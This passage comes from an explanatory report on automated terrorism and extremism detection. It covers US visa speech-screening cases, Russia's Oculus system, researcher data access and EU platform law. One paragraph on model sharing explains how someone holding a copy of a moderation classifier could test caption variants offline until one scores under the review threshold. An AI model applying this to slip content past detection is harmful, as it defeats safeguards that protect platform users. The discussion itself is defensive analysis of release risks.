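A California case went further because the *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, had sued over the laws themselves. On 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise ruled that the government could not use them to revoke visas or deport people for protected speech. She found the challenged provisions unconstitutional because they punished particular opinions and were too vague. She wrote that free speech "belongs to the people" (quoted in Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

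*UAW v. State Department* is the case most directly about software. The United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers filed it in New York in October 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represents them. The unions want the court to stop what EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) describes as a programme to watch, intimidate and silence lawful residents who express views the government dislikes. They allege that the government monitors every visa holder and permanent resident in the country. The government disputes this but submitted no evidence, as EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) points out.

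On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. EFF's *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026) quotes his view that it was "objectively reasonable" for noncitizens to hold back disfavoured opinions, given a credible threat of immigration action. Femia's *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (2026) describes the decision as the first major ruling in the unions' favour. But judges deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Hellerstein has not found that the government monitors everyone or uses AI to do so. The unions must now prove these claims, and the evidence they obtain may show what the software does.

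These victories have not protected everyone whom officials singled out. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, not the independent courts. Two ended the deportation cases against Öztürk and Mahdawi in early 2026, and the administration later dismissed both judges, who were still in their probationary periods. The department's appeals board then revived the case against Mahdawi, and another immigration judge ordered him deported. In July a federal appeals court ruled that Mahdawi could not challenge his detention separately from the deportation case, while a different appeals court allowed Suri to do so.

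In Khalil's case, the board held in April that Rubio's letter about foreign policy was "presumptive and sufficient evidence" that Khalil could be deported. It also found that he had left information about his work with the United Nations out of his application for permanent residence, a separate ground unrelated to his opinions. The ruling on the letter matters more for other people, because they can challenge very little if an official's assessment of them counts as proof that the assessment is correct.

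### From Hamas to "far-left terrorism"

The U.S. government began vetting visa applicants' social media accounts before "Catch and Revoke", and this vetting covers far more people. Since 2019 applicants have had to list every social media account they used in the past five years, according to EFF. In March 2025 Rubio ordered mandatory social media checks for certain student and exchange applicants. EFF reports that officials were to refuse applicants whose posts showed "a hostile attitude toward U.S. citizens or U.S. culture", including government and founding principles. The government's lawyers describe the order more narrowly. They say posts could prompt further questions about an applicant, and that consular officers could not revoke a visa on mere suspicion.

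The checks spread quickly. At the end of May 2025 the State Department began a trial with applicants connected to Harvard University. Consular officers asked them to make their social media accounts public, and considered whether having a private account or no account cast doubt on their credibility. In June the department extended the demand for public accounts to all student and exchange applicants, including people already in the country who needed a new visa. An applicant may therefore look suspicious just for keeping posts private. US Citizenship and Immigration Services had announced in April that it would treat antisemitic activity on social media as a ground for refusing immigration benefits.

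It is less clear how many people the government watches after they receive a visa. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting" and that this would include their social media. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York accepts that visa holders in general are subject to continuous vetting, but says the statement about social media is incorrect. The unions' claim of universal surveillance is therefore an allegation, but nobody disputes that student and exchange applicants are screened.

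Foreigners can also now lose their visas for comments on a wider range of subjects. The State Department says it has revoked the visas of several foreigners who celebrated the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One of them had written that Kirk "died too late". Approving of a killing after the event, however callous, is not the same as helping a terrorist group. The department found some of these posts without AI, because the Deputy Secretary of State had asked X users to report them to him. The department also adopted a policy against foreigners who work on content moderation, but a judge has temporarily blocked it, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

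On 16 July 2026 Rubio announced a ban on visas for people linked to "far-left terrorism". He argued that American counterterrorism had overlooked violence from the left since 2001. Much of the announcement, which Sledge (2026) quotes in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S*, concerns people who have supported or incited terrorism or financed violent crime, whom existing law already covers. But it also applies to members of far-left terrorist "and other aligned groups" who have "participated in economic sabotage". Lawyers and activists worry that this could include campaigns to boycott Israel or to sell shares in fossil fuel companies.

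The State Department has not said how it decides that a group is far-left, terrorist or aligned, and it did not answer The Intercept's questions about the terms. More than three weeks after the announcement, it was unclear how the department would use the policy, and some advocates suspected that it was mainly publicity. The wording does not limit the policy to people outside the United States. The policy cites the foreign policy law that the government had used against Khalil, and Judge Wise's ruling six weeks later should make it harder to use against people already living in the country for their opinions.

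If an agency gave this text to a language model as a definition of what to flag, the model would have to decide for itself whether a boycott is sabotage. People would do no better, since Röttger and colleagues found that annotators with only a short definition of hate speech agreed no more often than those with none. Vague wording therefore gives the person or model reading the posts a great deal of power over what gets flagged.

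### Russia's extremist list and Oculus

Russia shows how far a government can widen the label when its courts cooperate. In June 2021 a Moscow court banned the organisations of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny as extremist. In November 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist too. Because this movement has no members, leaders or offices, the authorities can treat almost any rainbow as a sign of involvement. Two months after the ruling, a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days over rainbow-coloured earrings. Since September 2025 Russians have also risked a fine for deliberately searching online for material on the official list of extremist works.

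Software is good at finding symbols. In February 2023, a centre run by Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, announced that it had launched an image-recognition system called Oculus. The centre said that Oculus searches pictures and video for extremism, calls for illegal gatherings, suicide, drug promotion and "LGBT propaganda", and that it can check more than 200,000 images a day at about three seconds each. At that speed, checking 200,000 images one at a time would take nearly seven days, so the system must process at least seven at once. About 500 people, each judging 400 images a day, could do the same work.

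These are the regulator's own figures for capacity. They do not measure how often Oculus is right, even by the standards of Russian law, or how many of its flags have led to a punishment. Oculus was already looking for LGBT content nine months before the Supreme Court's ruling, so the regulator did not need to retrain it for its flags to become far more dangerous to the people flagged. After the ruling, a picture that had counted as propaganda, which usually meant a fine, could become evidence of extremism, for which people can go to prison.

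In the American cases, judges have examined the government's conduct and ruled against it, whereas Russian courts issue the designations themselves. In both countries, an official or a court made the decisive choice of what to call extremist or terrorist before any software analyzed a post.

### Do people censor themselves?

The threat of deportation can affect many more people than the government deports. Axios reported in March 2025 that student visa holders were starting to avoid protests critical of Israel, but it gave no figures. The *Stanford Daily* said some international students were afraid to speak out, according to CBS News' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*. The most detailed figures come from the three unions, which surveyed their members for the lawsuit. They asked whether members knew of the surveillance programme and had changed what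 they did on social media because of it.

| Union | Responses | Knew of the programme | Of these, changed their activity | Noncitizens | Of these, changed their activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | over 1,000 | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| CWA | 223 | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

Across the three unions, 264 of 320 noncitizens had changed their activity, as had about 37% of the other respondents who knew of the programme, most of them presumably American citizens. In the AFT survey, 122 members said they had acted partly out of fear for international students they knew. People most often avoided criticising the Trump administration, followed by criticising Israel or expressing support for Palestinians. Officials had presented the programme as a search for supporters of Hamas, but it seems to have discouraged ordinary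 criticism of the government.

The effects extended beyond social media. Dozens of AFT members said they had become less involved in the union, for example by avoiding protests and meetings or turning down leadership roles. One union member decided not to report wage theft, according to EFF. In the CWA survey, 48 people said that accounts they used to rely on for information had stopped posting content the government might dislike or were posting less of it.

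These surveys are good evidence that self-censorship happened but weak evidence of how common it was. The UAW and the AFT heard from only about one member in a thousand, and people who were worried about surveillance were probably more likely to answer. The unions also had a lawsuit to support. Four fifths of the noncitizens in the table belong to the UAW, and most of those held student or exchange visas, so the results are weak evidence about other immigrants. Nobody checked respondents' accounts of their own behaviour against what they had posted.

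The gap between noncitizens and others is more persuasive than either percentage, since noncitizens have much more to lose. But the two groups may also differ in age, occupation and political interests. A stronger study would compare what foreign and American students in the same departments posted before and after March 2025, because both groups followed the same news. But the researchers would have to collect foreign students' political posts, and the students would have good reason to refuse.

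### The case for screening, and what automation changes

Governments have a legitimate interest in finding real supporters of terrorist groups. American law bars foreigners with certain connections to terrorism, and the First Amendment does not protect threats, incitement to imminent violence or material support for a terrorist organisation. A visa officer should not ignore an applicant's public offer to raise money for Islamic State. Software that flags such a post is useful, and may be fairer than relying on an anonymous website. A detector with a narrow, published definition of support for Hamas would probably not have flagged Öztürk's article.

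Officials also targeted and misjudged people long before they had AI. Abed Ayoub of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee told Axios that the model for "Catch and Revoke" was Operation Boulder, under which the Nixon administration infiltrated and watched pro-Palestinian groups in 1972. In 2012, according to EFF, border officials turned back an Irish traveller who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", meaning party there. About ten people produced the 2025 dossiers. Political targeting doesn't require automation, but automation removes some of the practical limits on it.

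The most obvious limit is cost. The unions' complaint refers to an estimated 1.5 million foreign students in the United States. If analysts spent an hour on each and cost $50 an hour, the work would take about 750 years of full-time labour and cost $75 million. A language model could read the students' posts for $15,000, assuming that each student has written 200 posts of 50 tokens (the fragments of words by which companies charge for such models) and that the model costs one dollar per million tokens. Matching accounts to the right people was a serious obstacle, as DHS found when it tested such tools, but rules that make applicants list their accounts and open them to the public largely remove it.

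Checking the results would still take a lot of work. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the students, ten analysts would have to clear 15,000 innocent people. An agency in that position will be tempted to act on flags it has barely examined, or to investigate only the people it already dislikes.

Automation also makes old posts more dangerous for the students who wrote them. Whenever the government adds a new target, such as economic sabotage, the agency can change the prompt and rerun the model on every post it has saved. Students therefore can't protect themselves by following today's rules, because they don't know which definition an official will apply to the same posts in three years.

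Automated detection could make decisions harder or easier to contest. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, lawyers could question the analysts under oath and read the memos in which officials admitted that the terrorism law probably did not apply. A score of 0.83 would not explain why an official wanted a name. In *UAW v. State Department*, after a year of litigation, the unions still could not establish which of their members the software had examined. However, a prompt is a written record of what the government was looking for. If an agency had to keep its prompts, scores and thresholds and disclose them to a court, a judge could see whether it had searched for support for Hamas or for criticism of Israel. Lawyers could also run the same prompt on other posts to see whom else it would flag, which they cannot do with an analyst's private judgement.

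## Who should have access to the data and the models?

Whoever builds a dataset or a detector has to decide who else may use it. A researcher who suspects that a platform's classifier mistakes prayers for propaganda needs the classifier or the examples it was trained on, and a lawyer who obtains an agency's prompt still needs posts to run it on. But the same materials could help a police force look for suspects or a propagandist get past a filter.

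Access to data has helped outsiders expose mistakes. Fernandez and Alani could point to harmless headlines labelled "radical" because other teams had shared their data, and Human Rights Watch found the Quran on the Xinjiang police's list only because somebody had leaked the list. Open data also lets a second team repeat a study, and it could help small platforms build detectors. The COUNTER project spent €72,000 on annotation, and a platform that can't afford that could train a detector on posts that others have labelled.

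### Posts, models and lists of files

Releasing a dataset of posts mainly endangers the people who wrote them. The posts may reveal their religion, politics and friends, and labelling them extremist adds an accusation that may be false. A border officer who found a traveller's account in Berger and Morgan's ranking couldn't tell whether it was one of the roughly 1,400 mistakes. A team can't take a dataset back once strangers have downloaded it. If the dataset also contains videos and magazines, it gives extremists' supporters propaganda that the platforms have removed.

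A trained model contains no readable posts, although attackers can sometimes extract fragments of the text it learned from. The larger risk of sharing a model is that extremists can use it to evade detection. Suppose a platform sends captions that score above 0.60 to a reviewer, and a recruiter has a copy of the classifier. He can write 200 versions of his caption, score them on his own laptop and post one that gets 0.55. If he could only query the classifier through the platform's server, the platform might notice 200 similar captions from one account and block it.

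Query access is also enough for many of the checks that outsiders want to make. A researcher could submit 1,000 ordinary prayers and count how many the classifier flags, without having a copy of it. But a police force with its own copy could lower the threshold to 0.30 and investigate everyone who scored above it, without the developers knowing.

Publishing a list of hashes would help researchers least, because hashes reveal little without the original files. But a propagandist could check whether his video was on the list and edit the video until it no longer matched, and police could use the list to search phones, as they did in Xinjiang. There is therefore a strong case for keeping hash lists closed, provided that independent auditors can check a sample.

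### From open download to locked archive

Anyone with a free Kaggle account can download the site's dataset of 17,000 pro-ISIS tweets, along with the users' account names, profile descriptions and locations. If the compilers mistook a journalist for a supporter, that journalist has no practical way to get their data removed, because nobody knows who holds copies.

Publishing only the ID numbers of posts gives the people who wrote them more control, since a later team can't download a post that its author has deleted. However, researchers need affordable access to the platform to retrieve the posts. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), X withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023. It now charges high fees. A list of IDs is therefore of little use to a doctoral student, but a government that can pay can still use it to find the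 account behind each post.

Riabi and colleagues call the COUNTER dataset "publicly available" and "freely available", but their ethics statement says they release it only to researchers who ask. The descriptions are compatible if "freely" means without payment. They say they restrict access because of the risk of profiling and pre-emptive prosecution, but they don't explain how they decide who counts as a researcher or whether an applicant can challenge a refusal. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude a small platform that wanted to train a moderation tool, even though the contractor labelled the posts for use in moderation.

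Jihadology is an archive of jihadist groups' videos, magazines and statements that the American scholar Aaron Zelin founded in 2010. For years anyone could use it. Academics relied on it because platforms kept deleting the originals, but critics complained that it gave the groups' supporters a dependable place to find propaganda. In 2019 Zelin relaunched the site with help from Tech Against Terrorism and put the most sensitive material behind a login for approved users who work in research, government, journalism or humanitarian work.

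Requiring an institutional email address to log in stops people from finding a beheading video through a search engine or sharing a link that anyone can open, though a determined supporter can still find the same videos on Telegram. It also makes access harder for people who have a good reason to look but no institution behind them, such as a freelance journalist in Syria or a retired analyst. A site can make it easier for them by accepting references or published work instead.

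Researchers have the least access to the industry's collections. Outsiders get only totals by category for GIFCT's hash database and statistics about TCAP's alerts. Tech Against Terrorism planned early on to let vetted academics use TCAP's archive, which would be more useful than any list of hashes because they could read the material and judge whether it was labeled correctly.

### What gets in researchers' way

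Researchers who can't get an existing dataset must collect their own, which has become harder. X ended free access to its data, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, add that TikTok's research interface is buggy and has unexplained gaps. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that a British taskforce concluded after a year's work that researchers still face significant barriers, including in work on national security.

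The taskforce examined three ways round the platforms' interfaces. Boutopoulou, the lead author of its report, describes them as complementary:

- Researchers could copy public pages automatically, known as scraping, with clearer guidance from regulators now and a legal safe harbour later.
- Users could donate their own data.
- An independent body could obtain data from platforms and pass it on to researchers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets the government create a framework for this, but decisions about its funding, governance and design remain.

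Scraping suits the study of public propaganda, but it can't retrieve posts that a platform has already removed. Donation is a poor way to study recruitment, because few recruiters will give researchers their messages. It could work well for studying mistaken removals, because activists and journalists who lost posts have good reason to share their removal notices. The independent body is the option furthest from existing, but only it could give researchers both the removed posts and the platform's reasons for removing them.

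Data protection law is another obstacle to sharing datasets. European and British law gives extra protection to information about religion and political opinions, which a dataset of suspected extremists almost inevitably contains. The law allows such information to be used for research, with safeguards. But researchers can't realistically get consent from 20,000 suspected Islamic State supporters, so their university has to be satisfied that there is another legal basis, and it will usually be wary of publishing the raw posts.

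British researchers can also break the law by possessing some of the material they study. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, and since 2019 it has covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. The courts have limited the offence to material of practical use, such as bomb-making instructions. This excludes most tweets and sermons but includes some issues of al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire*.

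A person with a reasonable excuse is not guilty, and Parliament made clear in 2019 that academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses. Once defendants produce evidence of such a purpose, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This protects them strongly in court but doesn't prevent an arrest. In 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham who was researching terrorism, over an al-Qaeda manual that was available on a US government website. They held him for nearly a week, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000. Students are much better protected if they record the project's purpose and get the university's approval before downloading anything, or if they read such a manual in an archive that the university controls.

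### The American visa policy

Foreign researchers also risk being denied US visas. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would start refusing them to people who had worked in disinformation research, content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, according to Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026). The government presents this as a defence of Americans against foreign censorship. A state may reasonably object when foreign officials try to control what its citizens say, but the policy covered many people who were not officials.

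The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics, journalists and research organisations, sued on 9 March 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* reports that some researchers had cut back their work, withdrawn from public advocacy or reconsidered whether they could keep working in the country. The institute represents the coalition, so it has an interest in stressing the damage.

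On its face, the policy only authorised investigations and didn't require officials to refuse or deport anyone (Ars Technica, *Judge*, 2026). Chief Judge James Boasberg still suspended it on 14 July. He found that noncitizens could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation" (quoted by Raymond, Reuters). According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), he also concluded that the policy discriminated by viewpoint because it penalised one side of the public debate about social media.

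The two sides then argued about how much of the policy he had suspended. On 1 October the court granted part of the coalition's request for clarification, and on 4 November it confirmed that the suspension also covered a paragraph still in dispute. The suspension lasts only while the case continues, so a foreign researcher planning a career in the United States can't yet rely on it.

The policy could make detectors worse as well as harm researchers. Moderation in Arabic, Somali or Pashto depends on people who know how speakers use those languages, many of whom are not American citizens. A linguist who fears losing a visa may decline to label posts for a platform or to publish evidence that a platform leaves terrorist recruitment online.

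### Europe's right to request data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request data from platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added Reddit to the list of covered platforms in August 2026. Stormfront and the Incels forum are far too small to be covered.

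The article gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts that anyone can read, and researchers apply to the platform itself. Article 40(4) covers data that outsiders can't see, and researchers must first get approval from a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides, and for most large platforms that country is Ireland.

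The second route could answer questions that this field has never settled. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who suggested that platforms' internal data might include how they categorise and flag problematic content. A team with a random sample of flagged posts in Arabic and Hebrew, and the reviewers' decisions on them, could calculate the error rates that BSR declined to publish for Meta. If the team also had a sample of unflagged posts, it could start to estimate recall.

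Such a study should fall within the Act's scope. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. The Act's list of these risks includes the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, so it covers both missed propaganda and wrongful removals.

The conditions for access are demanding. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. They also need a data management plan, security that meets international standards and an assessment of the risks to people's privacy. They must apply separately for each platform they want to study. Researchers outside the EU can apply too, which helps those who know the languages and conflicts concerned.

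Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. Two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 on five of seven grounds.

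The regulator found that Goanta and Iamnitchi hadn't proved they were eligible researchers, partly because they had sent documents in the wrong language. They also hadn't shown enough about their commercial independence, data security, choice of data and dates, or plans for publishing results safely. They take much of the blame, saying they had treated the form like a grant application when it was a legal procedure under Irish law. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which is sensible but favours rich universities.

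By 19 May the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained data. In mid-September, Weller said that the coordinators had still not approved any applications for non-public data. Tech Policy Press calculates that the whole process should take at most 175 working days. At that pace, a researcher who applied successfully on the first day would have had data by about July.

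After almost a year, researchers had obtained no data they could analyse under this right. Some of the delay is understandable, because the procedure is new, most of the work falls on one country's regulator, and coordinators put several rounds of questions to applicants before they consider approval. Strict scrutiny is also appropriate when the data could include private profiles of people whom software has marked as terrorists.

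For now, the Commission is enforcing Article 40(12), which covers public data, more strongly. It has opened several proceedings over access to this data and fined X. Platforms and researchers still disagree about what counts as public, and Weller said application procedures differ greatly between companies. A team could use public data to build a better negative class of news reports and prayers, but the data wouldn't include content the platform had removed.

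### A checklist for dual use

Researchers who obtain data have to consider how others could use the results. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language research as the malicious reuse of data, code or models developed without harmful intent. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people in the field between April and June 2022. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, the largest group (31.8%) said they did nothing.

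The true figure may well be higher. Another 208 people started the questionnaire but did not complete it, and those interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish. Nearly all the respondents worked in Europe or North America, so the survey provides little evidence about researchers in countries whose governments are most likely to demand their tools.

From the answers, Kaffee and colleagues drew up eight questions for researchers to answer in their papers:

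1. Did you state the intended use of what you created?
2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
3. Could anyone use it for military purposes?
4. Could anyone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
5. Could anyone use it to manipulate people, for instance by spreading disinformation?
6. Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse?
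7. Did your institution train you in ethics that covered misuse?
8. Did its ethics board review and approve the work for dual use?

The last question is needed because ethics boards usually consider harm to a study's participants but seldom the harm that others could do with the results. The checklist works best when researchers use it twice, when they choose a project and again before they release anything. The survey found that researchers think about misuse mostly while planning and writing, and much less after submitting a paper, when other people begin to download the data.

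For a terrorism detector, however, the answers to questions 2 and 4 are always yes. Researchers can't use the checklist to distinguish a project that should go ahead from one that shouldn't, and it has no question about who would lose if the team restricted its data. Kaffee and colleagues present it as a starting point and acknowledge that limiting access can also obstruct legitimate uses. Researchers in this field could usefully add two questions: which applicants would we refuse, and how would we find out if an applicant had misled us?

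A more awkward problem is that the definition counts violence as harm but not "sanction", which Kaffee and colleagues describe as violence that those in power consider justified, such as government penalties for breaking rules on technology. Taken literally, this could exclude a prison sentence for sharing an Islamic teaching in Xinjiang, because the authorities there consider it justified. Kaffee and colleagues are very unlikely to mean this, since their checklist includes a question about government surveillance. The most serious misuse in this field is often legal where it happens, so a definition should not depend on whether the government considers it justified.

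Technical safeguards against misuse don't help much here either. Kaffee and colleagues cite an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues built a language model that resists being adapted to a blocked task. This might stop someone from turning a translation model into a propaganda generator. But a moderator and a secret policeman would both use a terrorism detector to find certain posts, so there is no separate task to block.

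### Do restrictions still matter?

Restricting access to a dataset may do little to hinder a capable state, which can build its own. The Xinjiang police had a list and an app by 2017, and Russia's communications regulator had Oculus by 2023. The work has become much easier since then. Nikolaev and Mattheis needed only a written definition and an openly available model to search 200,000 documents. An interior ministry could do the same in any major language, using a definition that covers its critics. Access to COUNTER's 7,799 posts would add little to that ability.

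This objection is largely right about the ability to classify text. It should be judged by marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. Suppose that a ministry's general model finds 70 of every 100 posts it is looking for, and that training on a restricted dataset would raise this to 75. Withholding the dataset from the ministry protects the people who wrote the other five posts, but may also keep every honest researcher from checking the field's results. If the ministry can label its own examples, that protection won't last long.

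The calculation is different for the people whose posts are in the data. A ministry can use an old dataset, but not a language model, to find out who wrote in support of a banned group in 2015 and deleted the post a year later. Releasing the dataset therefore creates nearly all of the risk to those people. The American dossiers on student protesters are a similar case, since Canary Mission's ready-made list of names was probably more useful to the analysts than a classifier would have been.

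Restrictions still matter for files that are dangerous in themselves, such as weapons manuals. They also hinder anyone with fewer resources than a state. A local police force or a group that harasses activists may not build a dataset but would download one. In some languages, general models may also be too weak to replace posts labelled by native speakers, so restricting those posts can still limit misuse, though this protection will shrink as the models improve.

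Riabi and colleagues restrict COUNTER because somebody might use it to profile or prosecute people, but a better reason is that it contains real people's posts. To protect the people who wrote them, a team needs to restrict only the posts and can publish its guidelines, code, error rates and invented examples. A team trying to deny states the capability to profile or prosecute people would also have to hide its guidelines, code and model, and would probably still fail. Riabi and colleagues already include their guidelines and synthetic posts in their release, and neither would expose anybody.

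### What each safeguard prevents

Talat and colleagues recommend pseudonymisation, gated access, ethics review and safe sharing methods for research on radicalisation. These measures solve different problems, and none is enough on its own.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Reading a private person's name in the file | Searching the web for the exact words of a post |
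| Secure research room | Taking the posts away | Remembering a name, or misusing a published result |
| Licence terms | Misuse by institutions that fear a lawsuit or losing access | Misuse by anyone beyond the reach of the contract |

COUNTER's annotators pseudonymised the posts by inventing new names for private people. This prevents casual exposure, but it changes only the names. Riabi and colleagues report 649 replaced names in the 2,650 French posts. If that counts every replacement, at least 2,001 posts, or three quarters, contain no invented name. Anyone could paste a sentence from one of these into a search engine and, if the original is still online, find the account that posted it. Paraphrasing every post would prevent this, but it would also remove the slang and spelling that a detector has to learn.

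The COUNTER team reports pseudonymising all the English and French posts but only 1,500 of the 2,499 Arabic ones. Most of COUNTER's jihadist material is in Arabic, so wrongly identifying someone from those posts could have especially serious consequences.

In a secure research room, either a physical room or a locked-down remote computer, researchers can analyse the data but can't take it away. Staff check tables and models before releasing them. This is the best protection against copying, and it suits removed videos, moderation records and the originals behind a hash list. But it costs money, and such rooms often lack the computing power to train a large model. Staff also have to treat any model trained inside as a possible leak, because it may have memorised some of the posts.

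This kind of secrecy makes the results hard for others to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that researchers who obtain platform data under Article 40 won't be able to share it with anyone outside their team, including peer reviewers. The remedy is to let a second team check the results in the same room, using the same data. A regulator or archive could require this for any result that a platform or government intends to rely on.

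Licence terms can forbid users to identify people in the data, pass the data on or use it for law enforcement. They work on universities and companies, which have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. They would not have stopped the police in Urumqi, and they are nearly useless for a file that anyone can download under a false name. Their value depends on vetting users, because a team that knows who has each copy can ask for it back, warn people after a leak and refuse later requests.

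Talat and colleagues also recommend methods for training a model on posts without letting outsiders read them. In federated learning, several platforms each train the same model on their own posts and share only the changes to the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Both methods protect the people who wrote the posts, but they also prevent outsiders from inspecting the labels. If one platform has wrongly marked thousands of sermons as terrorist content, the shared model will learn that mistake, and the other platforms will use it without having seen the sermons. Neither method restricts how the owner uses the finished model.

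For a dataset like COUNTER, it would be reasonable to keep the posts in a secure room or release them under licence, and to let outsiders query the trained model through a server that limits and records their requests. Small platforms should be able to apply as well as academics. Whoever runs the scheme should publish the criteria, decide within a fixed time and give reasons for a refusal, as the Irish regulator did for Goanta and Iamnitchi. The decision shouldn't rest only with the organisation whose mistakes the applicant wants to study, because it is likely to refuse the applicants who would find the most.

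## What does the law allow and forbid?

A developer who has vetted a buyer still has to check what the buyer may lawfully do with a detector. The legal limits depend far more on how the detector is used than on the software itself. Suppose a French company builds a classifier that scores posts in Arabic, French and English from 0 to 1 for terrorist content. It sells the classifier first to a video platform with its European headquarters in Dublin, then to public authorities in the European Union, and finally to buyers abroad.

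| Buyer and use | Main law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Platform looking for posts to remove | Terrorist Content Online Regulation and Digital Services Act | Allowed, with safeguards for users |
| Police ranking the owners of accounts | AI Act | Allowed, with strict duties from December 2027 |
| Police predicting crimes from profiles alone | AI Act | Banned |
| Intelligence service doing either | National law and human rights treaties | The AI Act does not apply |
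| Foreign ministry watching its critics | Export control regulation | May need a licence, depending on the product and what the seller knows |

### The platform and the one-hour order

Platforms' most specific duties come from the European Union's Terrorist Content Online Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied since June 2022. It covers services that make users' material available to the public, but not email, private messaging, or groups whose administrator decides whom to admit.

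The Regulation's definition of terrorist content ranges from incitement to weapons instructions, but it has limits that matter for classification. Praise for an attack counts only if it creates a danger that somebody will commit another. Whether the material comes from a group on the EU's terrorist list is an important factor but not a decisive one. Polemical views in public debate don't count. The exemptions for journalism, research and similar purposes depend on why somebody published a post, which the French classifier often can't determine from the post alone.

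Suppose Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office finds a recruitment video on the platform. It can send a removal order with the video's exact address and a statement of reasons, and the platform then has one hour to remove the video or block it throughout the EU. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending its first order. The Irish authority gets a copy of the order and has 72 hours to examine whether it seriously or manifestly violates the Regulation or fundamental rights. The platform and the uploader each have 48 hours to request this review, and both can challenge the order in a German court. If the Irish authority finds a violation, the platform must restore the video. Removing content before review makes sense for a live-streamed murder, but a news report removed by mistake may be out of date by the time it is restored.

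The platform can obey such orders without a classifier. A national authority can declare a platform "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after the platform has received two final orders within 12 months. An exposed platform must take measures against such material, but it chooses which ones, and the authority can't require automated tools or general monitoring. X's *TERREG Report 2025* gives the company's terms of use and tools for reporting posts as examples of its measures.

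If an exposed platform chooses a classifier, it must provide safeguards against wrongful removals, "in particular through human oversight and verification". The Regulation doesn't say that a person must approve each removal, so a platform could argue that checking samples is enough. This rule doesn't cover platforms that no authority has declared exposed, but the Digital Services Act still requires them to give users reasons for a removal. Under that Act, all but the smallest companies must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints.

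Other duties link moderation to policing. When a platform removes terrorist content under an order or through the measures it takes as an exposed platform, it must keep the content and related data, such as the uploader's identity, login times and IP address, for six months for use in appeals and terrorism investigations. A platform that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly alert the authorities, but it doesn't have to search for such threats. The authority that issued an order can also forbid the platform to tell the uploader about it for six weeks, and can extend the ban by another six.

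### Orders, referrals and a late evaluation

EU member states issued 349 removal orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports the latest figures, from an evaluation that the European Commission adopted on 30 November 2026. Member states issued more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026. They also sent almost 190,000 referrals, which platforms are free to reject.

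The European Commission's counterterrorism plan, *ProtectEU* (2026), reports totals of 2,032 orders and 97,900 referrals by December 2025. If these totals are comparable with the earlier ones, orders rose by two thirds in about ten months and referrals nearly doubled.

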